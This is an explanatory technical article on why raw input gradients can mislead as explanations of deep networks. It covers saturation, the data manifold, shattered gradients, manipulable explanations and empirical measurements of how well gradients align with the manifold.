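# Why raw input gradients can mislead as explanations of deep networks: the data manifold and shattered gradients

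## What does an input gradient say about a prediction?

An input gradient is the vector of derivatives of one output of a neural network with respect to every input feature. For an image classifier, it holds one number per pixel and colour channel, which gives the rate at which the output would change if that value rose slightly. Researchers use input gradients, or quantities computed from them, to explain why a network made a particular prediction. This is a form of feature attribution, a branch of explainable AI that assigns each input feature a number meant to show how much it mattered to the prediction. Part of the appeal of input gradients is that they can be computed in a single backward pass through a trained network, without modifying it (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*).

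People usually want such explanations to check a model. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a medical classifier that has picked up image artefacts that are unrelated to the disease but happen to correlate with the diagnosis in a small dataset. An accurate attribution could expose the problem before a hospital relies on the model.

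### Classifiers, logits and the backward pass

A classifier takes an input x with d features, computes a score called a logit for each class, and predicts the class with the highest logit. Logits can take any real value. A final step, the softmax function, turns them into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits.

Explanations usually differentiate a class's logit rather than its softmax probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, observed that a class's probability can rise because the scores of other classes fall, whereas the logit measures only that class's score. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, recommend the logit because a probability close to 1 has almost no room to rise, so contributions to it shrink when the model is confident. They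 also note that a feature that raises all logits equally has no effect on the probabilities, even though the derivative of each logit with respect to it is not zero. They correct for this by subtracting the average weight across classes.

Many classifiers are ReLU networks. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of constants, called biases. Each unit in the layer then outputs its value if that value is positive and zero otherwise. A unit is active when its output is positive. A set of inputs with the same active units is called a linear region. Within a region, the network is a linear function plus a constant, so its input gradient is the same everywhere. At the border between two regions, the output is continuous but the gradient changes abruptly.

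A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show the computation:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3)

f = 3h₁ + 2h₂

At x = (1, 1) the values before the ReLU are 1 and −1, so h₁ is active, h₂ is not, and the score f is 3. The backward pass starts with 1 at the output and multiplies it by the output weights, which gives 3 for h₁ and 2 for h₂. Because h₂ is inactive, its 2 becomes 0. Multiplying by the first-layer weights and adding gives 3 · 2 + 0 · 1 = 6 for x₁ and 3 · (−1) + 0 · 1 = −3 for x₂, so the input gradient is (6, −3). If x₁ rises past 2 while x₂ stays at 1, h₂ becomes active and the gradient jumps to (8, −1), although the score passes continuously through 9.

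Deeper networks repeat the same two steps, multiplying by weights and blocking at inactive units, once per layer. The derivative for a feature is then a sum over all paths from that feature to the output, where each path through active units contributes the product of its weights. One forward and one backward pass compute the derivatives for all features. Removing features one at a time and recording how the output changes would instead take a separate forward pass for each feature, and a 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona et al. (2017) mention methods of this type that need up to hours for a single image.

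### Sensitivity and attribution

For a linear model, the input gradient is the vector of weights. Ancona and colleagues use the example of a model that predicts an investor's total capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05 · x₁ + 10 · x₂. The gradient is (1.05, 10) at every input, so an extra dollar in the second investment returns almost ten times as much as an extra dollar in the first. Suppose the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The model then predicts a total of $115,000, of which $105,000 comes from the first investment and only $10,000 from the second, even though the second has the larger gradient.

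Both rankings are correct because they concern different quantities. A derivative measures sensitivity, the change in the output per tiny change in a feature. Attribution in the strict sense is each feature's contribution to the output that the model actually produced. Ancona and colleagues call these local and global attribution, and argue that an explanation usually requires the global one. Sensitivity is the right quantity for someone who wants to know how to alter an input to change the prediction.

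To measure how much a feature contributes to a prediction, we have to compare the input with one in which that feature is absent. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) therefore defines attribution relative to a baseline input, and suggests a black image as the baseline for images. The same pixel can contribute a lot relative to one baseline and nothing relative to another.

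The simplest way to turn sensitivity into attribution is Input × Gradient, which multiplies each feature's value by its derivative, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. For the two investments it gives exactly 105,000 and 10,000. Shrikumar and colleagues proposed it in 2016 as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the feature were set to zero. A feature scores highly only if it is present in the input and the model is sensitive to it, the two conditions Samek and colleagues set for a contribution. The implicit baseline is an input of all zeros, so a zero-valued pixel gets an attribution of zero even where its darkness distinguishes one digit from another.

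In a nonlinear network the products need not add up to the score, though they do in any ReLU network without biases. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, states that the products add up only when the function is linear, which is slightly too strict. In the small network above, the only unit with a bias is inactive at (1, 1), so the products, 6 and −3, add up to the score, 3. At (2.5, 1) the products sum to 19 but the score is 13. The difference of 6 comes from the bias of the second unit multiplied by its output weight.

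### Saturation

Sensitivity and contribution differ most where a function has levelled off, or saturated. For example, f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x) rises from 0 at the baseline x = 0 to 0.993 at x = 1. Since x is the only feature, it accounts for the whole increase, but the derivative at x = 1 is only 5 · exp(−5), or 0.034. Multiplying the derivative by the input (Input × Gradient) still gives 0.034, about 3 per cent of the feature's contribution.

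In a ReLU network, the derivative can be zero even for an input that contributes to the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that, so its derivative at x = 2 is zero. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a version with two inputs, whose output stops rising once their sum reaches 1. When both inputs equal 1, both derivatives are zero. Removing just one of them also leaves the output unchanged, so the usual check of deleting a feature and observing the output misses its contribution too.

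Large networks saturate too. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) reports an experiment on Inception, an image classifier, that multiplied each image's pixel values by a factor α and tracked the score as α rose to 1. For most images the score had levelled off by α = 0.2. The softmax, which squeezes large logits into probabilities near 1, can't be the only cause, because images with final scores well below 1 showed the same pattern, as did the activations of intermediate layers.

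The derivative is correct in all of these cases, but it only describes how the output changes near the input, and the output rose elsewhere. Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to include that rise by adding up input gradients along a path from the baseline to the input.

### Early history

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed using the gradient to explain individual predictions before deep networks dominated image recognition. They worked with Gaussian processes, support vector machines and a nearest-neighbour classifier, and they differentiated the probability of a class, whereas later work mostly differentiates the logit. The sign of each entry in their "explanation vector" shows whether raising that feature makes the class more or less likely, and the size of the entry shows how strong the effect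 is.

Their most substantial test was in drug discovery. They trained a Gaussian process classifier on 2,000 chemical compounds to predict whether a compound causes mutations in DNA, using counts of 142 molecular substructures as features. They then computed the gradient for each of 4,512 other compounds. Of ten substructures already known to cause mutations, nine had mainly positive derivatives. Five substructures known to counteract such effects had negative derivatives and ranked near the bottom of all 142 features by average derivative. The gradients also matched a known exception. Epoxides make most compounds mutagenic but not steroids, and the derivative for epoxides was just below zero in almost all the steroids that contained them.

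This is good evidence that gradients can recover real structure from a model. However, the model was smooth and each of its features had a chemical meaning, so it was very different from a deep network that takes pixels as input. Baehrens and colleagues also reported failures. The explanation vector is zero where the class probability reaches its maximum, which can happen in the middle of a cluster of data. Near the edge of the training data, where a Gaussian process falls back towards a probability of 0.5, some vectors pointed away from the class they should have led to. Baehrens and colleagues did not think this was serious, because those vectors were very short.

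Simonyan and colleagues brought the method to deep networks in 2013. They started from linear models, where the size of a weight gives the importance of a pixel. They argued that a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the network near a given image by a linear function whose weights are the input gradient at that image. They took the absolute value of every derivative, kept the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel, and called the resulting picture a saliency map. The term now covers any image attribution displayed as a picture.

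They tested the maps by using them to find objects. Their network had learned from 1.2 million photographs with class labels but no object positions. They gave the pixels with the highest and lowest saliency to a colour segmentation program and drew a box around the region it returned. This procedure had an error rate of 46.4 per cent in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, compared with 29.9 per cent for the winner, a fully supervised system. So large derivatives tend to fall on the object. The test is much weaker evidence about individual pixels, because the segmentation program filled in parts of the object that the map had missed. Ancona and colleagues also note that a map of absolute values doesn't separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. Many later methods start from the same backward pass. SmoothGrad, for example, averages input gradients over copies of the image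 with random noise added.

### The data manifold and the two objections

Saturation limits how well a derivative measures an input's contribution to a prediction, but the derivative still measures the prediction's sensitivity to small changes in that input. The objections to raw gradients based on the data manifold and network depth go further, and explaining the manifold objection requires some geometry.

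Real inputs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible inputs. An image with random pixel values looks like television static, and so do almost all possible images. Researchers therefore commonly assume that real data lie on or near a surface, called the data manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the input has features. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) reports that a number of empirical studies support this assumption for natural images, although the exact shape of the surface remains unknown.

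At each point of the manifold, the tangent space consists of the directions in which a small step stays close to the manifold. For a picture of a handwritten 3, such a step might slant the digit slightly more or thicken its stroke slightly. Brightening one isolated background pixel produces an off-manifold picture. Directions at right angles to the tangent space are called normal directions. Any gradient splits uniquely into a tangent component, which lies in the tangent space, and a normal component, which is at right angles to it.

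The simplest example is a line in the plane. Suppose that the two features are readings from two thermometers in the same room, and that x₁ = x₂ in all the data. The manifold is the diagonal line, with tangent direction (1, 1) and normal direction (1, −1). Suppose also that a model's input gradient is (5, 1). Averaging the two entries gives the tangent component, (3, 3), and subtracting this from the gradient leaves the normal component, (2, −2). If the room warms by 0.1 degrees, both readings rise by 0.1 and the output grows by 5 · 0.1 + 1 · 0.1 = 0.6. The tangent component alone gives the same 0.6, because the normal component adds 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. The normal component would affect the output only if the thermometers disagreed, which never happens in these data. The raw gradient therefore makes the first thermometer look five times as important as the second, although the two are equal in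 the tangent component.

A line in a space of two features has one tangent direction and one normal direction. More generally, a k-dimensional manifold in a space of d features has k tangent directions and d − k normal directions. For images, k is much smaller than d, so there are far more normal directions than tangent ones.

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) argue in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that training determines a classifier only in directions along the data manifold, while many explanation methods respond mainly to directions perpendicular to it. Much of an input gradient could then reflect how the network happens to behave away from the data and have no bearing on how it classifies real inputs.

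*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) reports that in deep ReLU networks without skip connections (links that add a layer's input to its output), gradients at different inputs become less correlated as depth increases, until they resemble white noise, at least before training. If trained networks behave similarly, a gradient-based explanation could change completely between two images that look alike and receive almost the same score.

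## Why does training leave much of the gradient undetermined?

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss that depends only on the network's outputs at the training inputs. If all inputs lie on a data manifold, two networks with the same outputs on the manifold have the same training loss and the same test error. Their outputs can still differ off the manifold, so their input gradients can differ too.

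If two functions agree on the whole manifold, their gradients there can differ only in the normal component. When an input moves along the manifold on a path x(t), the output of a function f changes at the rate ∇f(x) · x′(t), where x′(t) is a tangent direction. This rate is the same for both functions on every such path, so their gradients have the same tangent component. No path on the manifold runs in a normal direction, so the agreement doesn't constrain the normal component.

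For a k-dimensional manifold in a space of d features, agreement therefore fixes k numbers in the gradient at each point and leaves d − k free. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, estimated k for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. Their three methods gave values between about 13 and 38. Even the highest leaves 746 of the gradient's 784 numbers free.

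A finite training set constrains even the tangent component only indirectly, because the loss depends on the network's outputs at the training points, not on its slopes between them. A network that also predicts well on new data must roughly follow the right function along the manifold, which limits how wrong its tangent slopes can be. Good test results don't limit the normal component in this way, because the test inputs also lie on the manifold.

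### A loan classifier with two gradients

Anders and colleagues illustrate the problem with a bank that decides on loans by logistic regression, which computes a linear score and converts it to a probability. The features are gender, coded as 1 for men and −1 for women, with a weight of 0.9, and income, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with a weight of 0.1. The classifier discriminates severely against women, and the gradient of the score, (0.9, 0.1), makes this obvious.

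Now the bank adds a third feature, the tax each applicant pays, which is always 40 per cent of income. With a weight of 0 on taxes, the gradient is (0.9, 0.1, 0). Every applicant satisfies 0.4 × income − taxes = 0, so the bank can add any multiple of the left-hand side to the score without changing a single prediction. Adding 1000 times that expression gives the gradient

(0.9, 0.1, 0) + 1000 · (0, 0.4, −1) = (0.9, 400.1, −1000).

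A man with a scaled income of 0.5 pays 0.2 in tax. His original score is 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95, and his new score is 0.9 + 200.05 − 200 = 0.95. But gender now makes up less than 0.1 per cent of the gradient's total absolute value. Input × Gradient is just as misleading, assigning 0.9 to gender, 200.05 to income and −200 to taxes. An auditor who relied on either explanation would conclude that the bank looks at applicants' finances and hardly considers their gender.

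The vector (0, 0.4, −1) is normal to the plane that contains all the applicants. The two gradients have the same tangent component, about (0.9, 0.086, 0.034), in which gender again dominates. Both gradients are correct derivatives. Under the second classifier, taxes 0.01 above the expected amount would lower an applicant's score by 10 points, enough to reverse almost any decision. But no such applicant exists when the tax rate is fixed, so this sensitivity doesn't affect how the bank treats anyone.

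The example needs an exact relation between features. If tax rates varied even slightly, a weight of −1000 would produce absurd decisions that somebody would notice. Anders and colleagues call the example oversimplified, then ask how much of this freedom remains for neural networks and curved manifolds.

### How far can an explanation be changed?

Anders and colleagues consider any classifier with bounded derivatives whose data lie exactly on a smooth k-dimensional manifold in a d-dimensional input space. They prove that for any target explanation, meaning a desired gradient at each input, a second classifier has the same outputs on the whole manifold and a gradient there that differs from the target by a mean squared error of at most k/d. With k = 38 and d = 784, this bound is about 0.05.

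The proof uses coordinates adapted to the manifold. Near any point, let u₁, …, u_k run along the manifold and let v₁, …, v_{d−k} measure the departure from it, so that every v is zero on the manifold. If f is the original function and tⱼ is the desired derivative in the j-th normal direction, define

F(u, v) = f(u) + t₁(u)·v₁ + … + t_{d−k}(u)·v_{d−k}.

On the manifold every v is zero, so F equals f. The derivative of F with respect to vⱼ is tⱼ, so all the normal derivatives match the target exactly and only the k tangent derivatives can be wrong. A standard technique from geometry blends these local functions into one smooth function on the whole space. Anders and colleagues rescale both explanations so that every entry lies between −0.5 and 0.5, which they regard as harmless because it leaves the relative importance of the features unchanged. Each wrong entry then adds a squared error of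 at most 1, so the mean squared error over all d entries is at most k/d.

The rescaling and the special coordinates make the result weaker than it first appears. If the earlier thermometer example is extended to 100 thermometers that always agree, the manifold is a line and k/d is 0.01. If the original gradient is 0.05 for every thermometer and the target is −0.05, both vectors lie along the line, so changing the normal component can't bring the gradient closer to the target. The mean squared error is 0.1² = 0.01, which satisfies the bound even though every sign is wrong.

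The theorem does guarantee that a manipulator can fully control the normal part of the explanation. When k is much smaller than d, this part makes up nearly all of most targets, because a picture chosen without regard to the data lies mostly in normal directions. The manipulator can also enlarge the normal part until the tangent part is barely visible, as the factor of 1000 does in the loan example.

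The theorem establishes only that a suitable function exists, and a real network might be unable to represent it. Anders and colleagues therefore trained existing image classifiers further, keeping the outputs close to the original ones while making the explanation of every training image look like the number 42. They used MNIST, FashionMNIST (a similar set of clothing pictures) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles). They manipulated gradients, Input × Gradient, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation.

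The manipulation carried over to test images. The structural similarity between the explanations and the picture of 42 was about 0.8, where 1 means identical, and accuracy changed by about 0.2 per cent. Accuracy fell more on CIFAR10, from 92.47 per cent to between 91.53 and 92.08 per cent, depending on the explanation method. The original and manipulated networks therefore disagreed on some images, and some of the change in the explanations may have come from tangent directions. Most of it probably came from the normal component, because the two networks' explanations looked alike again after Anders and colleagues removed that component.

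### Adding the same function to every logit

Training also leaves logit gradients partly undetermined for a reason that doesn't depend on the data manifold. Adding the same number c to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by exp(c). For example, logits of 2 and 1 give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and so do logits of 7 and 6.

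The added number can vary from input to input. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding the same function g(x) to all the logits leaves every probability and every loss value unchanged, but shifts each logit's gradient by ∇g(x). Since g can be any function, the gradient of a single logit can be anything.

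This is worse than the manifold problem in one respect. The two loan classifiers disagree about hypothetical applicants whose taxes don't match their income, whereas two networks whose logits differ by a shared g(x) give the same probabilities at every possible input. Because g can vary along the manifold, even the tangent component of a logit's gradient is arbitrary.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, demonstrated the effect on VGG19, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They changed every logit by adding ten times the summed activations at the top-left position of the network's last pooling layer. They then explained its predictions with Grad-CAM, which produces a heatmap from a layer's activations and the gradients of a class score with respect to them. The heatmaps computed from logits highlighted the top-left corner whether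 the image showed a football, a maze or a dog, while those computed from probabilities stayed the same. Further training would not remove the addition, because the addition does not affect the loss. Grad-CAM uses gradients with respect to an internal layer, but the same shift would also alter the input gradient of a logit.

This problem is easy to avoid, because the shift g(x) cancels in the difference between two logits and doesn't affect probabilities. Subtracting the average across classes, as Shrikumar and colleagues proposed, also removes it, because g(x) appears in each logit and in their average. The softmax argument is therefore a reason not to explain a single logit on its own. The manifold argument applies to all of these quantities, because their derivatives normal to the manifold have no effect on the outputs for real data.

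Srinivas and Fleuret also asked why the gradients of ordinary networks have any recognisable structure if training permits arbitrary ones. They hypothesised that the logits come to resemble the logarithm of the probability density of the images in each class, so that the gradients reflect the structure of the data. To find out which gradients training normally produces, rather than which it permits, we have to look at how it changes the weights.

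### What gradient descent does to the normal component

The simplest case is a linear model of the two thermometers, f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ = x₂ in all the data. Gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the prediction error times the input (x₁, x₂). Because the two readings are equal, every update adds the same amount to both weights, so w₁ − w₂ never changes.

Suppose the correct output rises by 6 per degree, so the two weights must add up to 6. If the random initial weights are (2.5, −1.5), training adds 2.5 to each and ends at (5, 1), the gradient in the earlier example. If they are (−1, 1), training ends at (2, 4). Both models fit the data perfectly, but the first thermometer looks five times as important as the second in one model and half as important in the other. The models differ only because they started from different random weights.

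*Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (He, Tsai and Ward, 2022) proves that the same thing happens in ReLU networks of any depth if the data lie in a linear subspace (a flat manifold through the origin). Each unit in the first layer has a vector of weights, one per input feature. A step of gradient descent changes this vector by a sum of training inputs, each multiplied by a number from the backward pass. Because every input lies in the subspace, so does the sum. The part of each first-layer weight vector normal to the subspace therefore keeps its random initial value throughout training, whether each step uses all the data or a random batch.

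The network's input gradient is a sum of the weight vectors of the active first-layer units, each multiplied by the derivative that reaches that unit in the backward pass. Its normal component is therefore a combination of random initial vectors, and training changes only their multipliers. The proof covers plain and stochastic gradient descent, but it doesn't automatically extend to Adam, a popular alternative that rescales each weight's update separately, because the rescaled updates can leave the subspace.

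He and colleagues illustrated the effect with a network that classified 98.14 per cent of MNIST test images correctly. They altered its first-layer weights along the direction in which the images vary least. The output for a real image of a 2 stayed the same until they also moved the image in that direction.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, calculated the size of the leftover noise for a network with one hidden layer, in which they trained only the first-layer weights. Let a be the share of hidden units that are active for a given input and b the share of directions that are normal to the data. With standard initial weights, the length of the gradient's normal component is very probably between √(ab/2) and √(2ab). If half the units are active and 90 per cent of the directions are normal, the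 range is 0.47 to 0.95.

This is large relative to typical inputs. An input with 784 features of size about 1 has a length of 28, while the scores of the inputs that are hardest for the network to classify grow only slowly with the number of features. A comparatively short step in a normal direction may therefore be enough to change the predicted class. A large gradient at the input doesn't prove this, because the gradient may change along the step, but Melamed and colleagues prove it separately for networks with few hidden units compared with the number of normal directions. In those networks, moving in one fixed normal direction changes the predicted class of every input in the subspace, although the necessary distance varies.

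Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, removes the noise gradually. With a step size η and a decay strength λ, each step multiplies the normal part of the weights by 1 − ηλ, and nothing else changes it, so a fraction (1 − ηλ)ᵀ remains after T steps. For η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, 61 per cent remains after 10,000 steps and 0.7 per cent after 100,000.

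Smaller initial weights reduce the noise. Melamed and colleagues tested this on MNIST images projected onto a 32-dimensional subspace. When they shrank the initial first-layer weights, it took larger changes perpendicular to this subspace to alter a prediction, while the size of the change needed within the subspace stayed almost the same. This is good evidence that the initial weights cause the sensitivity. *Neural Networks Efficiently Learn Low-Dimensional Representations with SGD* (2022) reports a related result for inputs that vary in all directions but whose labels depend on only a few of them. The first-layer weights converged to the relevant directions only with weight decay, and the proof generally requires strong decay.

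The function shared by all logits also depends on initialization. The derivatives of the usual classification loss with respect to the logits always sum to zero, so gradient descent leaves the average of the last-layer weight vectors across classes at its initial value unless weight decay shrinks it.

### Data that lie only near a subspace

Real data lie only approximately in a linear subspace. Melamed and colleagues report that 153 of 784 directions account for 95 per cent of the variance in MNIST, and 216 of 3,072 directions do so in CIFAR10. The images still vary a little in the remaining directions, so gradient descent can still adjust the weights along them.

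When the data vary only slightly in the directions normal to the manifold (at right angles to it), training learns the weights in those directions very slowly. He et al. found that the time a linear network takes to learn the right normal weights is proportional to 1/σ², where σ is the data's small standard deviation in the normal directions. If the data vary a hundredth as much in one direction as in another, the network needs about ten thousand times as long to learn the corresponding weight. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) also relies on gradient descent converging faster for weights along the manifold than for normal weights. Training that stops when the predictions are good will usually stop long before the normal weights have settled.

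Longer training helps only with enough data. In the linear case, the normal weights that best fit N noisy examples can be as large as a constant times 1/(σ√N), because they also fit chance correlations between the noise and the labels. When σ is small and there are too few examples, training to the end can leave these weights larger than they were at initialization. He et al. found that ReLU networks need many more examples than linear ones to keep their normal derivatives small.

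### When training itself produces a normal component

Haldar and colleagues dispute how important the frozen weights are. Once a network classifies all its training data correctly, further training on the usual loss increases its weights without limit. The frozen part stays the same size, so its share of the total tends to zero. They therefore attribute the effect that Melamed and colleagues describe to short training and large initial weights. They accept that the effect can still matter in practice, because real training always stops.

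In their account, the network learns the normal component. They model the data as several clusters, each on a flat surface with its own offset. Within a cluster the offset is constant, so its direction is largely normal to the surface. But offsets differ between clusters, which helps separate the classes, so training gives them weight.

A pixel with the same value in every image is a direction in which the data never vary, but training can still change its weights. If the value is 0, the weights keep their initial values. If it is 0.5, the pixel acts as an extra bias, and training changes its weights as it would any bias. In both cases the input gradient at that pixel is generally not zero, even though the pixel can't distinguish one image from another. Routine preprocessing can turn the first case into the second by shifting black pixels from 0 to another value.

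In simulations with such clusters, Haldar and colleagues found that small initial weights and weight decay made networks only slightly more robust and left them about as sensitive to changes in normal directions. They also trained networks to tell dogs from churches at three image resolutions. As the number of input values rose from 12,288 to 307,200, the estimated dimension of the data hardly changed, but the networks became easier to fool. This fits their theory, but it isn't a clean test, because they allowed the same maximum change per pixel at every resolution, so images with more pixels could change more in total.

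The argument for frozen weights fails on most curved manifolds. On a circle in the plane, the horizontal direction is normal to the circle at the rightmost point but tangent at the top. The data vary both horizontally and vertically, so gradient descent changes every weight. Melamed and colleagues leave open when their results extend to curved manifolds.

Bordt and colleagues prove that good predictions don't rule out normal gradients on curved manifolds either. For any number of features above one, they construct a manifold and a classifier that makes no test errors, but whose gradient is tangent to the manifold for more than 49 per cent of the data and normal to it for more than 49 per cent. The classifier is a very wide ReLU network with one hidden layer and the largest possible margin between the classes. Gradient descent tends towards solutions of this kind, so normal gradients can arise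 without anyone manipulating the model.

Their manifold is a closed curve that follows the edges of a cube or hypercube, with rounded corners. Half of its length runs parallel to the first axis and half perpendicular to it. The label is the sign of the first feature, and the data leave a small gap around zero. The best classifier depends only on the first feature, so its gradient points along the first axis everywhere. The gradient is therefore tangent to the curve on the parallel stretches and normal to it on the perpendicular ones.

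In this construction, the first feature decides the label, and the gradient identifies it correctly even where the data vary only in some other direction, so the normal gradients are not noise. A large normal component can therefore be left over from the initial weights, or it can reflect a feature that separates distant parts of the data, and we can't tell which from its size alone.

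## How much of a real network's gradient follows the data?

To measure how much of an input gradient lies along the data manifold, we need the manifold's tangent directions at that input, and nobody knows them for natural images. Bordt and colleagues therefore generated images from a manifold they could compute, trained classifiers on them, and split the resulting gradients into tangent and normal components. Their measurements are the main evidence on how large the normal component is in ordinary networks.

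### A manifold from an autoencoder

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an image with d values into a code of k numbers, and the decoder turns the code back into an image. Training makes the decoded image as similar as possible to the original.

As the k code numbers vary, the decoder's output moves over a surface of up to k dimensions in image space. A small change to one code number shifts the image along this surface, so the derivatives of the image with respect to the k code numbers span the tangent space. Backpropagation through the decoder computes these derivatives.

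Bordt and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on the handwritten digits of MNIST, using only ten numbers to encode each image. This type of autoencoder can also produce new images from random codes, so they decoded random codes into images of 32 × 32 pixels and labelled them with a separate classifier, which had matched the original labels on 96 per cent of MNIST test images. They were more likely to keep an image if the classifier was confident about it, so ambiguous digits are rarer than in the original data. The new dataset, MNIST32, lies exactly on a ten-dimensional manifold in a space of 1,024 dimensions.

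This doesn't work well for photographs and medical scans, because decoders with short codes generate poor new ones. For these, the researchers passed real images through an autoencoder and trained the classifier on the reconstructions, with the original labels. The reconstructions also lie on the decoder's surface, but that surface is only an estimate of the one the real images lie near.

### The tangent fraction

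The measure is the length of the tangent component divided by the length of the whole vector:

tangent fraction = ‖tangent component‖ / ‖whole vector‖

The tangent fraction is 1 for a vector that lies along the manifold and 0 for one at right angles to it. It can be computed for the gradient or any other attribution. In the earlier loan example, it is 0.999 for the original classifier and 0.0008 for the disguised one.

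Even a random vector has a tangent component. On average, its squared length divides evenly among d perpendicular directions, so the k tangent directions account for k/d of it. Taking the square root gives an expected tangent fraction of about √(k/d). For MNIST32 this is √(10/1024), or about 0.1, so only a fraction clearly above 0.1 is evidence that an attribution is related to the data.

### Results for ordinary networks

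On MNIST32, Bordt and colleagues trained a small convolutional network that classified more than 99 per cent of test images correctly. The input gradient of the predicted class's logit had a mean tangent fraction of 0.31, about three times the chance level.

The tangent and normal components of the gradient are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up to the gradient's squared length. A tangent component 0.31 times as long as the gradient therefore accounts for 0.31², or about a tenth, of the squared length, not 31 per cent. The normal component accounts for the other nine tenths and is about three times as long as the tangent component. A saliency map of such a gradient mostly shows sensitivity to changes that never occur in the data.

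The network has still learned something about the manifold, because the ten tangent directions, out of 1,024 in total, account for a tenth of the gradient's squared length. A small step in a random tangent direction typically changes the logit about 3.3 times as much as an equally long step in a random normal direction. The normal component is longer only because there are about a hundred times as many normal directions.

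The result for photographs is weaker. For CIFAR10, Bordt and colleagues used an autoencoder that compresses the 3,072 values of each image to 144 numbers, so a random vector would have a tangent fraction of about 0.22. Their classifier was 94.1 per cent accurate on test images, but the gradients they later showed to people had a mean tangent fraction of only 0.27. A fraction of 0.27 corresponds to 7 per cent of a gradient's squared length, compared with 5 per cent for a random vector.

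They also tested enlarged digits, a set of handwritten letters and digits, chest X-rays and photographs of retinas, and report that the mean fraction of the gradient that follows the data was above chance on all six datasets. For the X-rays, this result depends on which chance level is correct. The printed level is 0.20, but the stated sizes, 7,168 code numbers and 57,344 pixels, give 0.35, and the plotted fractions lie between about 0.15 and 0.40. The printed level would be correct if each greyscale image filled three colour channels, which is plausible because the classifier had already been trained on colour photographs.

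Other attributions were usually better aligned than the gradient. On MNIST32, Input × Gradient had a mean tangent fraction of 0.40. It was also the best-aligned method on CIFAR10, and SmoothGrad was the best aligned on the letters, X-rays and retinas. Bordt and colleagues state that Input × Gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all improved on the gradient on every dataset, but they also write that SmoothGrad did not improve on it on MNIST32. When they repeated the whole MNIST32 procedure ten times with new random seeds, the order of the methods stayed the same in nine runs, and in the other run no method improved on the gradient.

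Input × Gradient's advantage on digits probably comes partly from the multiplication itself. Brightening a black background pixel moves the image in a direction almost entirely normal to the data manifold, and multiplying by the pixel's value of zero removes the derivative there, whatever the network computes.

### Larger images and other manifolds

MNIST32 is unusually simple. Its manifold has fewer dimensions than any of the estimates by Haldar and colleagues for the original MNIST digits, and the autoencoder has removed details that a classifier of real images could use. A longer code would preserve more of them but raise the chance level. The best image generators at the time needed codes almost as long as the images themselves, and when k equals d, every vector has a tangent fraction of 1.

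Bordt and colleagues tested the effect of image size by enlarging the MNIST32 digits to 256 × 256 pixels, which keeps the manifold at ten dimensions but lowers the chance level to 0.012. The tangent fraction fell for every method, and they suggest that alignment becomes harder as k/d shrinks. However, they also replaced the small network with ResNet18, a much deeper residual network, so image size may not be the only cause.

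Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, measured the same fraction for face classifiers. They defined the manifolds using generative adversarial networks, which also turn a short code into an image. With both a low-resolution and a high-resolution generator, the gradients of standard classifiers aligned with the manifold only slightly better than random vectors did. When they adjusted the generated faces to make the classifier more confident that the faces showed a chosen person, its confidence rose steadily but the tangent fraction stayed low.

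These are gradients of a loss at generated faces rather than gradients of a logit at real photographs. Using a loss is the smaller concern, because a loss gradient is a weighted sum of logit gradients. The larger one is that the generator and the classifier were trained on images of different people. The generator's surface could lack directions in which the classifier's training images vary, which would make the measured alignment too low. Even so, the result agrees with the one for CIFAR10, and together they suggest that 0.31 against a chance level of 0.1 is a favourable case.

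Simpson, Costanza and colleagues (2025), in *Tangentially Aligned Integrated Gradients for User-Friendly Explanations*, reused Bordt and colleagues' code on MNIST32, CIFAR10, pictures of clothing and photographs of faces. On MNIST32 and CIFAR10, they found that Integrated Gradients was less well aligned than the raw gradient with each of four common baseline inputs, the opposite of what Bordt and colleagues had found. Whether Integrated Gradients improves alignment therefore seems to depend on details of the set-up.

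They also report that Integrated Gradients falls far below the level of a random vector on CIFAR10, but this follows from a mismatch in their plot. They measured the share of the squared length that lies in the tangent space, which is k/d, or 0.05, for a random vector, but compared it with √(k/d), or 0.22. The gradients with a tangent fraction of 0.27 would also fall below 0.22 if measured this way, because their share of the squared length is 0.07.

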